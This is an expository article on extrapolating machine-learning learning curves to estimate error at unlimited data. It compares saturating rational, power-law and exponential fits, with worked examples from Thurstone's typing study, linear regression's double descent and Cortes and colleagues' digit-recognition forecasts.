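# Estimating a model's performance at unlimited training data by fitting saturating curves to small-sample measurements

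## Learning curves, their limits and the formulas fitted to them

In machine learning, a learning curve shows how well an algorithm performs on new data as the number of training examples grows. Most learning curves improve steeply at first and then flatten. Labelled examples cost money, so people with small datasets often want to know what error they would get with more data, such as ten times as much or an unlimited amount. A common way to estimate the error with unlimited data is to train the same algorithm on several small training sets of increasing size, measure its error each time, fit a saturating curve to the measurements, and use the value at which the curve levels off as the estimate.

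The estimate of a model's performance at unlimited training data is an extrapolation from measurements at a few finite training-set sizes. How much to trust it depends on how the measurements were made and which formula was fitted to them.

### Definition and measurement

A learning algorithm A (a learner, for short) takes a training set S_n of n examples from some distribution P and returns a predictor. The risk R of that predictor is its average loss over the whole distribution. In classification the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which makes the risk an error rate. The risk depends on which n examples happened to land in the training set, and one unlucky draw can mislead. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, therefore define the learning curve as an expectation over all training sets of the same size:

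R̄_n(A) = E[ R(A(S_n)) ], where S_n is a random sample of n examples from P.

The neural-network literature often also uses "learning curve" for the error of a single training run plotted against the number of optimisation steps. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, call this an iteration learning curve. The training set stays fixed, so the curve's limit shows how much a learner can get out of the examples it already has, but not what further examples would add. Here the horizontal axis is the number of training examples unless the text says otherwise.

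Researchers can't compute the expectation exactly because P is unknown, so they estimate it at a few training-set sizes, which Mohr and van Rijn call anchors. A simple method is to train on n randomly chosen examples, measure the error on the rest, and average the errors over repeated random draws. Viering and Loog consider this a good alternative to cross-validation, in which n can't exceed the size of the training fold and the examples removed to make smaller training sets go unused.

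The number of repeats varies a good deal. *scClassify*, a method for identifying cell types from gene-activity data, uses 20 random splits at each size. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, averages 25 repeats per curve. Averaging 25 independent runs would reduce the random error to a fifth of that of a single run, but these runs are not quite independent because they all draw on the same finite dataset, so the reduction is somewhat smaller.

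Many learners also have settings the user must tune, such as the strength of a penalty on complexity. Viering and Loog advise retuning at each training-set size measured, because the best setting can depend strongly on that size. If the user tunes only once, on a small sample, the curve may flatten early, and the limit estimated from it will then be too pessimistic.

### Three limits

People use the word "limit" for at least three numbers, and only one of them comes out of a curve fit.

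The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could reach on the given inputs. It is above zero whenever the same input can belong to more than one class. The best member of a particular model class, such as all linear classifiers, may have an error above the Bayes error. The asymptote of a fit is the value the fitted formula approaches as the training set size n grows. It estimates the error this learner, with this tuning, would reach with unlimited data, which may be higher than the lowest error possible in its model class.

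An exact result that Viering and Loog report shows how far apart these can be. Take inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the probability of the first class at input x equal x. The learner is the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point. Its expected error is

1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1] and an example belongs to the first of two classes with probability x. The nearest-neighbour rule then has an expected error of 0.5 with one training example, about 0.344 with ten, and 1/3 in the limit. The best possible rule predicts the first class whenever x exceeds 1/2. It errs with probability min(x, 1 − x), which averages 1/4, so the nearest-neighbour rule's limiting error is a third higher than the Bayes error. Two well-placed training points with the right labels would make the nearest-neighbour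 rule identical to the best rule. With unlimited data it still does worse, because it copies the noise in whichever single label lies nearest. A perfect extrapolation of this learning curve would therefore give 1/3, which is higher than the irreducible error.

The same review also gives a result for a probabilistic model with d parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood to n examples. For large n, the model's expected cross-entropy (a loss that penalises low probability on the true label) behaves like H0 + d/(2n), where H0 is the best possible value. If the true distribution lies outside the model class, the curve keeps this form, but H0 becomes the loss of the closest model in the class and d becomes an effective number of parameters. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't show whether the loss is approaching the best possible value or only the best value this model class can reach.

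*Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers* fits the curve 0.02 + 1.052·N^(−0.597) to the error of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and calls the constant term "the so called Bayes error", which is the lowest error any classifier could achieve. The fit doesn't support that reading, since another classifier on the same data could level off at a different error. *scClassify* fits the same kind of formula but takes the constant as the maximum accuracy of the classifier used, which is the defensible interpretation. The error at which a classifier levels off is an upper bound on the Bayes error, but the fitted constant provides that bound only if it estimates the limit well.

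### The saturating rational function

Among the formulas that level off, the saturating rational function has a conveniently readable form:

y(n) = (y0·k + y∞·n^c) / (k + n^c)

Here y is the measured quantity (usually an error), y0 is its value at n = 0, and y∞ is its asymptote. The positive constants k and c determine how y changes from y0 to y∞ as n grows. Viering and Loog list the formula as MMF4, after the growth model of Morgan, Mercer and Flodin.

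Subtracting y∞ from both sides leaves k(y0 − y∞)/(k + n^c) on the right. Dividing top and bottom by k, and writing h for k^(1/c), gives

y(n) = y∞ + (y0 − y∞) / (1 + (n/h)^c).

At n = h the denominator equals 2, so the curve has covered half the distance from y0 to y∞, which makes h the half-saturation size. Suppose a two-class learner starts at chance, y0 = 0.5, and has y∞ = 0.1, h = 100 and c = 1. Its error is 0.1 + 0.4/2 = 0.30 at 100 examples and 0.1 + 0.4/10 = 0.14 at 900.

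The exponent c determines how long the curve's tail is. Covering 90% of the distance to the limit takes a training set 9^(1/c) times the half-saturation size, which is 3 times when c = 2, 9 times when c = 1 and 81 times when c = 0.5. When c is small, even a wide range of anchors may contain only the early part of the descent, and the rest has to be extrapolated from the formula.

When n is much larger than h, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula turns into

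y(n) ≈ y∞ + (y0 − y∞)·h^c·n^(−c).

This is a power law with offset, y(n) = a + b·n^(−c), with the same exponent and asymptote as the full formula. In the example, where b is 40, the power law gives 0.144 at 900 examples and the full formula gives 0.140. At 9,900 examples both give 0.104. At 100 examples the power law gives 0.50 and the full formula 0.30. As n approaches 0, the power law goes to infinity, while the full formula approaches y0.

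A rational function is a ratio of two polynomials, so the formula is strictly one only when c is a whole number. With c = 1 it is a hyperbola. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) uses the term more loosely, for curves of this form with c fixed at 1.808. An error curve with c at or below 1 is steepest at the start, while one with c above 1 falls slowly at first, then steepens and flattens, in an S shape. No choice of constants makes the curve fall, rise and fall again.

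### Rival formulas

The power law with offset is the most common alternative. Viering and Loog find that studies of empirical curves often favour it, and they consider the offset nearly essential for hard real-world problems, because without it the predicted error falls to zero as the data grows. *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) uses a four-parameter version with a shift, which gives accuracy as a − (b·N + c)^(−d), where N is the number of examples and a is the asymptote. The shift c keeps the value finite at N = 0. When d = 1, this formula is the hyperbola in different notation.

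With an exponential with offset, a + b·exp(−r·n), each equal-sized block of additional examples removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the asymptote a, so the curve flattens much sooner than a power law. Some studies have also fitted a logarithm, which never levels off. Viering and Loog distrust it because many performance measures have bounds, which a logarithm must eventually cross.

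The choice can matter even when the fit at the anchors is perfect. Suppose a learner's errors at 100, 200 and 300 examples are 0.300, 0.2333 and 0.200, exactly the values of the worked example above. Three formulas with three free constants each can pass through all three points:

| Formula | Constants | Error at n = 900 | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating rational function, c fixed at 1 | y0 = 0.5, h = 100 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
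| Exponential with offset | distance to the asymptote halves every 100 examples | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Power law with offset | exponent about 0.28 | 0.127 | −0.073 |

At three times the largest anchor, the predictions differ by four percentage points. With unlimited data, they range from an error rate of 16.7% to an impossible negative one. Three anchors are too few to distinguish the formulas, which would take more anchors and larger ones. Real measurements are also noisy, and noise can affect the estimated asymptote more than forecasts close to the data. A later section covers which formula extrapolates best in practice, using evidence from about two hundred datasets.

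### Fitting by least squares

Noisy measurements do not lie exactly on any simple curve, so the curve is usually fitted by least squares. This means choosing the constants that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the measured values and the curve's values at the same sample sizes.

Algebra gives the best-fitting straight line directly, but a saturating curve with an unknown exponent has to be fitted by search. In the usual method, nonlinear least squares, a program starts from a guess, adjusts the constants to reduce the sum of squared errors, and stops when it can find no further improvement. The search may stop at a fit that isn't the best overall, and NIST, the US standards institute, warns that such solvers are particularly sensitive to their starting values. Running the search from several different guesses is an easy way to reduce this risk.

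Some researchers avoid the search by taking logarithms, since a power law without an offset becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes. Viering and Loog point out that this finds the best fit on the log scale, and that minimizing squared error on the original scale requires the nonlinear method. Taking logarithms also fails when the curve has an unknown offset, which is the number the fit is meant to estimate.

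Ordinary least squares treats all anchors as equally reliable, but Mohr and van Rijn describe each measured value as the true curve plus random noise whose variance may differ between anchors. Weighted least squares accounts for this by multiplying each squared gap between the fitted curve and a measurement by a weight. NIST's *Weighted Least Squares Regression* recommends weights inversely proportional to the variance, which give the most precise estimates. An anchor whose average has a standard error of 0.02 then gets a quarter of the weight of one with a standard error of 0.01.

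However, the variances are themselves estimates. NIST cautions that when they are estimated from few repeats, the results can be "very badly and unpredictably affected", especially at the extreme values of the horizontal axis. This is a problem for learning curves because the largest anchors take the most compute to repeat and carry most of the information about the asymptote.

Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, fitted a power law with offset and weighted each point in proportion to its training-set size, reasoning that points from larger training sets are more informative about how the curve will continue. They had 12 curves, each an average of 100 runs. They refitted each curve as points were added, making 568 fits in all, and compared the predictions with measured accuracy at larger sizes. The weighted fit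 had a smaller average error than the unweighted one on 11 of the 12 curves and the same average error on the other.

The evidence is weaker than the number of fits suggests, because successive fits to one curve share nearly all their points. Nine of the 12 curves also come from active learning, where an algorithm picks the training examples, so they are not learning curves in the sense defined above. On the three curves with random sampling, weighting reduced the typical prediction error from 2.01 to 1.15 percentage points on the first dataset and from 0.56 to 0.46 on the second; the third was the tie, at 0.32. Weighting towards large n therefore looks sensible, though the test covered only sizes the researchers could measure, not the asymptote.

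It is good practice to test a fit on anchors it has not used, because a formula with four constants can follow the noise in eight or ten points. Viering and Loog recommend splitting a learning curve's points into a fitting set and a test set, as one splits the data for a classifier. If the aim is extrapolation, the test set should hold the largest anchors. NIST says that extrapolations, which are estimates outside the observed range, "require caution", and an asymptote is the most extreme extrapolation possible.

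### Thurstone's typists

The practice of fitting a saturating curve to early progress to find out where it will end is older than machine learning. L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, wanted to "predict the limit of practice before it has been attained". Thurstone (1919), in *The Learning Curve Equation*, tried some forty equations on published records of human learning and settled on a hyperbola:

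Y = L(X + P) / ((X + P) + R)

Y is attainment, X is the amount of practice and L is the limit of practice. P expresses earlier experience as an equivalent amount of practice, and R is large when the learner approaches the limit slowly.

Thurstone's subjects were 83 students at the Duff Business School in Pittsburgh, who took a four-minute typing test once a week during the 1916–17 school year. He measured attainment in words typed in four minutes, ignoring errors, and practice in pages typed since the start of the course. His horizontal axis was therefore practice, not training-set size. A student carries skill over from one page to the next, whereas a machine-learning curve is made by training a new learner at each training-set size and averaging over many possible training sets.

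The unit of practice also affected the curve's shape. Thurstone first planned to measure practice in weeks, but the students' effort varied too much. Plotted against weeks, the same records curve upwards at first and flatten only after about 70 words, close to a third of the eventual limit, as Thurstone had derived from the hyperbola for practice measured in pages.

With no computer to search for the constants, Thurstone straightened the curve. Write K for P + R and Y1 for the score before any practice. The equation then rearranges to

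X·Y/(Y − Y1) = L·X/(Y − Y1) − K,

which is a straight line if one plots the left-hand side against X/(Y − Y1). Ordinary least squares gives the slope, which is L, and the intercept, which is −K. For the average record of the students who remained in the main analysis, Thurstone obtained

Y = 216(X + 19) / (X + 148).

In the notation above, y∞ is 216 words in four minutes, h is 148 pages and c is 1. The starting value of 27 words came from ten other students who had never used a typewriter before. Thurstone also fitted a separate curve to each student, and the limits of these curves averaged 214 words.

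In the straight-line form, any error in Y affects both axes, and Y1 enters every point, so the initial score weighs more than any other, as Thurstone noted. Direct nonlinear fitting remained impractical for decades. In *Learning Parameters, Aptitudes, and Achievements*, Stake (1961) tried to fit 2,880 records of schoolchildren with a different hyperbola, which Thurstone had published in 1930 and which relates accumulated errors to accumulated successes. Each step of the least-squares search took about five seconds on an IBM 650 computer, and most of the curves Stake tried had not converged after eight steps. Stake gave up on least squares and instead used hyperbolas through the origin and two averaged points.

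Stake called the 1930 curve a rational hyperbola. Thurstone used "rational" for an equation that follows from known relations and "empirical" for one that merely fits the data, so the term here does not refer to a ratio of polynomials. The 1919 hyperbola was empirical, since nothing known about learning required it.

Thurstone acknowledged that the figure of 216 words depended on progress continuing after the measurements as uniformly as it had during them. In the monograph, he distinguished this predicted limit from a limit actually reached, and none of these students had reached theirs. The only outside check was that 216 words, or 54 a minute, agreed well with average typing speed.

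Thurstone also selected the sample. Of the 83 students, he dropped 20 for irregular attendance and another 12 because their records were erratic or had the wrong shape, which left 51. Five of those 12 had curves that still looked straight. Thurstone argued that a straight line could not continue forever, since it would lead to infinite typing speed, and that scatter in the scores must be obscuring the bend. Without a visible bend, he could not determine the limit. He concluded that the hyperbola described about four learners in five, and that the precision of the constants depended on how strongly the record curved and how little it scattered. The close fit to the average of the remaining 51 is weaker support for the formula than it looks, because he had already excluded records of other shapes.

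In Thurstone's fits to individual students, those with high predicted limits tended to approach them slowly (the correlation between L and R was 0.75). Thurstone interpreted this psychologically, and it may reflect a real pattern among typists. It may also come partly from the fitting, because over a short, gently curved record, a curve with a high limit and a slow approach passes through almost the same points as one with a lower limit and a faster approach.

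## Linear regression, where the curve is exactly a rational function

Thurstone chose the hyperbola because it fitted the typists' records. For linear regression on normally distributed inputs, the learning curve can be derived mathematically, and it is a hyperbola with a known asymptote. One can therefore fit a formula to a few points on the curve and calculate exactly how far the estimated limit is from the true one.

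### The error with more examples than features

Suppose each example has a vector x of d features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and an output y = x·β + ε. The vector β holds d fixed, unknown coefficients, and ε is normal noise with variance σ². Least squares chooses the coefficients β̂ that minimise the sum of squared errors on the n training examples. The test error, which is the mean squared error on new examples, can't fall below σ² because nothing in the training data predicts the noise in a new example.

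The test error exceeds σ² by the squared distance between β̂ and β. When n is at least d, that distance comes entirely from noise in the training outputs, and its expected square is σ² times the expected trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs.

Each diagonal entry belongs to one feature. Take that feature's column of n values and subtract whatever part of it the other d − 1 columns can reproduce. The entry is 1 divided by the squared length of the remainder. Because the subtraction removes d − 1 of the column's n dimensions, the squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with n − d + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom has mean 1/(m − 2) when m is above 2, and an infinite mean otherwise. The d entries therefore average 1/(n − d − 1) each, and the expected test error is

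σ² + σ²·d/(n − d − 1) = σ²(n − 1)/(n − d − 1), for n above d + 1.

The numerator and denominator are both linear in n, so this is a rational function in the strict sense. It approaches σ² as n grows and has a pole at n = d + 1, where the denominator is zero. It has the same algebraic form as the saturating rational function with c = 1 and k = −(d + 1), but the earlier definition excludes it by requiring k to be positive. A solver that fixes c at 1 and keeps k positive can only shrink k towards zero, where the formula becomes a + b/n.

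Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, credit this part of the curve to a 1983 analysis by Breiman and Freedman. They also cover a model that leaves out some of the relevant features. The omitted features act as extra noise. If they contribute a variance of τ², the error becomes (σ² + τ²)(n − 1)/(n − d − 1), where d counts only the features in the model. The curve has the same shape and the same pole, but its asymptote is σ² + τ². Even a perfect fit would recover only this sum, so we couldn't tell from it how much of the error better features could remove.

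Correlation between the features doesn't change the formula, as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, because least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible linear mixing of its inputs. Non-Gaussian features change it, though often not by much. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that for any distribution of features, no method can guarantee an excess error below σ²d/(n − d + 1) for every possible β. With 50 features and 100 examples, that bound is 0.98σ² and least squares on Gaussian features has an excess of 1.02σ², so Gaussian features are close to the easiest case. Mourtada also showed that, under some regularity conditions, the excess is at most about σ²d/n once n is much larger than d, even if the true relationship isn't linear.

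Those conditions exclude some common data. A feature that is zero for most examples has some chance of being zero in the whole training set, which then contains no information about its coefficient. The worst-case expected error for such features is infinite at every n.

### Why the error peaks near n = d

With fewer examples than features, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data perfectly. The usual choice is the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared coefficients), which is also where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero. For this choice and independent features, Belkin and colleagues derived an exact error of

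σ² + ‖β‖²(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n − 1), for n up to d − 2,

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. The middle term is the part of the signal that the learner misses. The minimum-norm solution lies in the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span, and a random space of that size captures on average a fraction n/d of β's squared length. This term falls steadily as examples arrive. The last term comes from fitting the noise, and it grows without bound as n approaches d. The expected error is infinite at n = d − 1, d and d + 1.

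Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains why the noise term grows. When n is far below d, many coefficient vectors fit the data, and some of them are small. At n = d only one vector fits, and it usually has to be very large to reproduce the noise. The last few examples before this threshold cause the growth. An example's squared length averages d, but when the training set already has d − 1 others, only about 1 of that lies in a direction they don't cover. The coefficients therefore have to change a lot in that direction to match the new output exactly, including its noise. Nakkiran averaged 50 trials of a simulation with 1,000 features and found that the error fell, rose to a peak at 1,000 examples and fell again, in close agreement with the theory.

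When d = 50, σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 4, the expected error is 5 with no data and falls to 4.04 at 24 examples. It then climbs to 6.2 at 40 examples and 49 at 48. Beyond the peak, it falls from 51 at 52 examples to 6.6 at 60, but it doesn't drop below its level at 24 examples until 68. If the signal is weaker than the noise, the error starts rising from the first example.

Measurements from the left of the peak can be misleading. An exponential with offset fitted through the errors at 10, 17 and 24 examples levels off at 3.93, almost four times the true limit of 1. Those three points show no sign of the peak or the long fall after it. Close to the peak, the average error is hard to measure. Any single training set of 50 examples gives a finite error, but a few very bad draws dominate the average, so it doesn't stabilize with more repeats.

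Regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, can remove the peak. Viering and Loog report that with independent features of equal variance, the peak vanishes when the penalty is optimal at each n, but that performance depends heavily on this tuning. In *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, a 2025 analysis of regression with 512 features, a penalty of 10⁻⁵ was too small, and a large peak remained where n equals the number of features.

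The peak also depends on the minimum-norm rule. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025) proves that, with Gaussian features and noise, the log loss of the maximum-likelihood linear model never gets worse with more data, even when the model must also estimate the noise level. That is consistent with the curve above the threshold, where each added example lowers the error. Below the threshold, all perfect fits do equally well on the training data, so maximum likelihood alone doesn't choose among them.

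The error of linear classifiers trained by minimum-norm regression also peaks near n = d. A later section covers how often peaks appear in a large database of learning curves.

### Fitting formulas to the exact curve

With d = 50 and σ² = 1 as before, noiseless measurements of the expected error would be 2.02 at 100 examples, 1.34 at 200, 1.111 at 500 and 1.053 at 1,000. Since the excess over σ² is close to d/n for large n, a + b/n seems a natural formula to fit.

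| Formula | Training-set sizes fitted | Estimated limit (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b/n | 100, 200 | 0.65 |
| a + b/n | 500, 1,000 | 0.994 |
| Power law with offset | 100, 200, 500 | 1.058 |
| Power law with offset | 200, 500, 1,000 | 1.012 |
| Hyperbola with a free pole | 100, 200, 500 | 1.000 |

The estimate of 0.65 is below the noise floor, so no predictor could achieve it. Between 100 and 200 examples the true excess drops from 1.02 to 0.34, a factor of three. In a + b/n, the excess can only halve when n doubles, so the fit has to put the limit lower to match the drop. For a fit through any two sizes n and 2n, the estimate is too low by

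σ²·d(d + 1) / ((n − d − 1)(2n − d − 1)).

Far from the threshold, this error shrinks roughly as the inverse square of n/d. Getting within 1% of the true limit takes a smaller anchor of about 396 examples, about eight times the number of features.

Fitting the exponent too makes the estimated limit too high instead of too low. A power law with offset fitted to the errors at 100, 200 and 500 examples has an exponent of 1.79, steeper than the true long-run exponent of 1. The fitted curve flattens too early, at a limit of 1.058, and the true curve is already below that at 1,000 examples. Fitting the three larger sizes instead lowers the exponent to 1.29 and the limit to 1.012.

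A hyperbola with a free pole, y = a + b/(n − p), has the right form. Multiplying out gives

n·y = a·n + p·y + (b − a·p),

which is linear in the three unknowns a, p and b − a·p, much like Thurstone's straightened equation. The errors at 100, 200 and 500 then give a = 1, b = 50 and p = 51 exactly. Real measurements would be less kind, though the damage is modest in this case. If the measured error at 500 were 0.01 too high, the estimated limit would be 1.017.

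The free pole works because theory supplies the formula. For most learners, nobody knows the exact curve, and there may be no single threshold. A more general approach is to fit only anchors well past any threshold, then refit after dropping the smallest ones. A jump from 0.65 to 0.994 when the anchors change shows that the first estimate was unstable.

### When theory gives 1/n, and when decay is slower

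The 1/n tail also appears outside regression. The general result for maximum likelihood in the previous section, H0 + d/(2n), has the same form, as expected for a model with a fixed number of parameters whose form matches the data. Shun-ichi Amari proved a related result for noiseless two-class problems in *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993). The average predictive entropy, which measures the learner's remaining uncertainty about the next label, falls as d/n whatever the machine's architecture, where d is the number of adjustable parameters.

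The error rate is less uniform. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, found four kinds of behaviour for large n:

- With noiseless labels, the error falls as 1/n if exactly one setting of the parameters is correct.
- With noiseless labels and a whole region of correct settings, it falls as 1/n².
- With noisy labels and a deterministic machine, it falls as 1/√n.
- With noisy labels and a machine that itself gives probabilistic answers, it behaves as c + a/n.

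Only the last of these resembles regression, with error approaching a limit above zero at a rate of 1/n. The results rely on what physicists call the annealed approximation, which replaces a hard average with an easier one. Viering and Loog describe a two-dimensional problem where the exact error is 2/(3n) and the approximation gives 1/n. The approximation gets the exponent right but overstates the error by half, so these results are better evidence about the shape of a curve than about its constants.

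Slower decay appears when the model class is so rich that there is always more to learn. Kernel regression, which in effect fits a linear model with a very large or infinite number of features, is a good example. Each component of the data has an eigenvalue λ, a measure of how strongly it shows up in the kernel. The method in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) starts by solving

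Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n

for κ, where δ is the strength of the regularisation. Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 1 and gives the fraction of component i that the learner picks up. Without regularisation, n examples therefore buy n components' worth of learning. If there are only d components, all with equal eigenvalues, each fraction is n/d, as in minimum-norm regression below the threshold. The resulting error formula is exact only in a limit of many examples and many components, but numerical experiments find it accurate at modest n.

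When the eigenvalues fall off gradually, many minor components remain to be learned after the important ones. For Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian relative of kernel regression, Viering and Loog report that if the eigenvalues fall as i^(−r), the excess error falls as n^(−(r−1)/r) once the error is well below the noise level. With r = 2, the rate is 1/√n. As r grows, the rate approaches 1/n, which is the rate for a model with a fixed number of parameters.

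The rate also depends on the number of inputs. If the learner can assume only that the target function has s derivatives, the best rate it can guarantee with d inputs is n^(−2s/(2s+d)). For s = 2, the exponent is 4/5 with one input and 1/6 with twenty. Halving the excess error then takes 2.4 times as much data with one input and 64 times as much with twenty. At an exponent of 1/6, a tenfold increase in data removes only about a third of the remaining excess, so most of the drop to the asymptote happens at sample sizes larger than any practical anchor.

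### Exponential decay in classification

Some classifiers improve faster than any power law on easy problems. For example, if two equally common classes lie far apart, the nearest-neighbour rule from the previous section misclassifies a point only when all n training examples come from the other class, so its expected error is 2⁻ⁿ. In the earlier example, where the classes overlapped, the same rule's error approached its limit of 1/3 at a rate of about 1.5/n². The choice of formula therefore depends on the problem as well as the learner.

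Classical theory gave a worst-case rate of 1/n, but experiments by Cohn and Tesauro in the early 1990s often showed faster, exponential decay. Cohn and Tesauro trained neural networks on four synthetic problems. According to Viering and Loog, the two problems with binary features gave exponential curves, while a power law was a better fit for the two with real-valued features, though the difference wasn't always clear.

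Schuurmans (1997), in *Characterizing Rational Versus Exponential Learning Curves*, traced the mismatch to the classical analysis letting the worst-case problem change with n, whereas someone measuring a learning curve has one fixed problem. With a fixed problem and noiseless labels, any learner that fits its training data perfectly achieves exponential decay if it chooses from a finite set of classifiers. For continuous sets, no learner can beat 1/n decay, which Schuurmans calls "rational", on every problem.

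Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues give a short argument for a finite set of classifiers in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020). Let ε be the lowest error rate among the classifiers that make any mistakes. Each of these classifiers gets n random examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the set contains N classifiers, the probability that at least one faulty classifier gets all n right is at most N(1 − ε)ⁿ. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.027 at 100 examples and less than one in a million at 200.

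The argument fails when faulty classifiers can be arbitrarily close to perfect. One example is the set of classifiers that label a real number positive if it exceeds some threshold. The training data confine the threshold to the gap between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one, and that gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Bousquet and colleagues proved that in the noiseless case the optimal rate for any non-trivial set of classifiers is either exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

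Arbitrarily slow rates make extrapolation difficult. They arise, for example, when the set includes essentially every possible classifier. A learner can still reach zero error in the limit on every noiseless problem, but for any rate, however slow, there is some problem on which the learner converges more slowly. Measurements at finite n therefore can't bound how much further the error will fall without further assumptions about the problem.

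Noisy labels change the rates. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) gives four possible kinds of rate for the excess over the best error that the set of classifiers allows. Finite sets keep their exponential rate. Some infinite sets, such as thresholds restricted to whole numbers, come arbitrarily close to an exponential rate without reaching it. Thresholds on the real line slow from 1/n to a rate guaranteed only to be faster than 1/√n, possibly by very little. The remaining sets are still arbitrarily slow.

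A game distinguishes these infinite sets. An opponent names points one at a time, and the learner chooses a label for each. The learner wins once no classifier in the set agrees with all the labels so far. With thresholds on the real line, the opponent can play forever by always naming a point inside the remaining gap, where some threshold fits either label. With thresholds on the whole numbers, the learner can label the first point positive, which leaves only finitely many thresholds, and then rule out at least one more with each new label until none is left. Hanneke and Moran showed that sets on which the opponent can't play forever get the near-exponential rate. A harder version of the game, which uses growing groups of points instead of single points, identifies the sets with arbitrarily slow rates.

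These theorems describe the best rates that learners can guarantee as n grows, with constants that depend on the problem. A particular learner's curve may fluctuate below such a bound, and a handful of anchors may all come before the long-run rate takes hold. The theorems can therefore make a formula more or less plausible, but they can't show that a particular fit is correct.

### One learner, two shapes

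Even with the learner held fixed, the shape can depend on how often different cases occur. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, works with a very simple learner that handles a situation correctly once it has met it and fails on every situation it hasn't. If situation k has probability p_k, the expected error after n examples is the total probability of the situations not yet seen:

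Σ p_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ.

With K equally frequent situations, this is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/K), an exponential curve. If the frequencies instead follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, the k-th most common situation has a probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)). After n examples, the learner has met most of the situations whose probability is above about 1/n, roughly the n^(1/(1+β)) most common ones. The total probability of the rest gives an error proportional to n^(−β/(1+β)), a power law.

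With 100 equally frequent situations, the error is 37% at 100 examples and 0.7% at 500. With Zipf frequencies and β = 1, it is about 7% at 100 examples and still 3% at 500. The Zipf error is lower at 100 examples because a few common situations make up most of the cases, and higher at 500 because the rare ones take so long to appear.

Marcus Hutter had already derived the same exponent in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). He fitted power laws to the exact Zipf curves and found the fit reasonably good but not perfect. A power law also fit the learning curve of a word-classification task built from the first 20,469 words of a book.

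Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects the environment. That is convincing for this learner, which, as Novikov acknowledges, can't generalise from one situation to another, but less secure for learners that can. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data built up in L layers from v possible symbols, where each symbol expands into others by one of m equally likely rules. Even with equal frequencies, the curve is S-shaped rather than exponential, with its steep part near v·m^L examples, and experiments with deep convolutional networks confirmed this. With v = 10, m = 5 and L = 3, the drop would come at around 1,250 examples, so anchors of a few hundred would mostly show the plateau before it.

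Several mechanisms can also produce the same curve. Novikov points out that a mixture of exponentials with different rates can add up to a power law, and that telling the two apart takes measurements over a very wide range. In the Zipf case, if the number of situations is large but finite, the error is a finite sum of exponentials. It can follow a power law while new rare situations keep turning up, then fall exponentially once the learner has seen nearly all of them. A power law that fits every available anchor may therefore stop holding at larger n.

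## Handwritten digits in 1993: using training and test error together

The fits described so far use only test error. Training error, the learner's error on the examples it trained on, takes almost no extra work to measure. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, used both to forecast how well a neural network would recognise handwritten digits after training on a database too large for routine experiments.

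Cortes and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories had 60,000 digit images and many possible network designs. Training a single design on all the images could take three weeks. Training every design on 10,000 images and keeping the best would be faster, but it works only if the ranking stays the same on the full set. They give an example with three classifiers in which the best one at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for a database of more than 15,000.

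Such crossings are common. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression, a linear classifier, with decision trees. Their learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, and logistic regression tended to do better on small samples and trees on large ones. This fits the pattern in *Supervised Classification* (2017), where simple classifiers usually improve quickly but level off early, and complex ones take longer but reach a lower error.

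### Two curves with the same limit

Training error usually rises with n. A network can fit every peculiarity of a few examples, but this gets harder as examples accumulate. Meanwhile the test error falls. An unlimited training set would represent the whole distribution, so the two errors would then be equal. Cortes and colleagues therefore used the power law with offset for the test error and a similar curve, approaching from below, for the training error:

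test error = a + b/n^α

training error = a − c/n^β

All the constants are positive, and both curves approach a. If the exponents are equal and b = c, adding and subtracting the two equations gives

test error + training error = 2a

test error − training error = 2b/n^α.

Half the sum is therefore an estimate of the limit at every n. Taking logarithms of the difference gives

log(test error − training error) = log(2b) − α·log n,

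which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. An unknown offset normally prevents this trick, but here the subtraction cancels it.

To forecast the test error at full size, one measures both errors at several intermediate sizes and plots the logarithms of their sum and difference against log n. The plot of the sum should be a flat line whose height gives a, and the plot of the difference should be a sloping line whose slope and intercept give α and b. These constants then go into the first equation to calculate the predicted error.

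For example, suppose the test error is 0.15 at 400 examples and 0.125 at 1,600, while the training error is 0.05 at 400 and 0.075 at 1,600. Half the sum of the two errors is 0.10 at both sizes. The difference between them halves from 0.10 to 0.05 when n quadruples, so α is 1/2 and b is 1. The predicted test error at 40,000 examples is 0.105.

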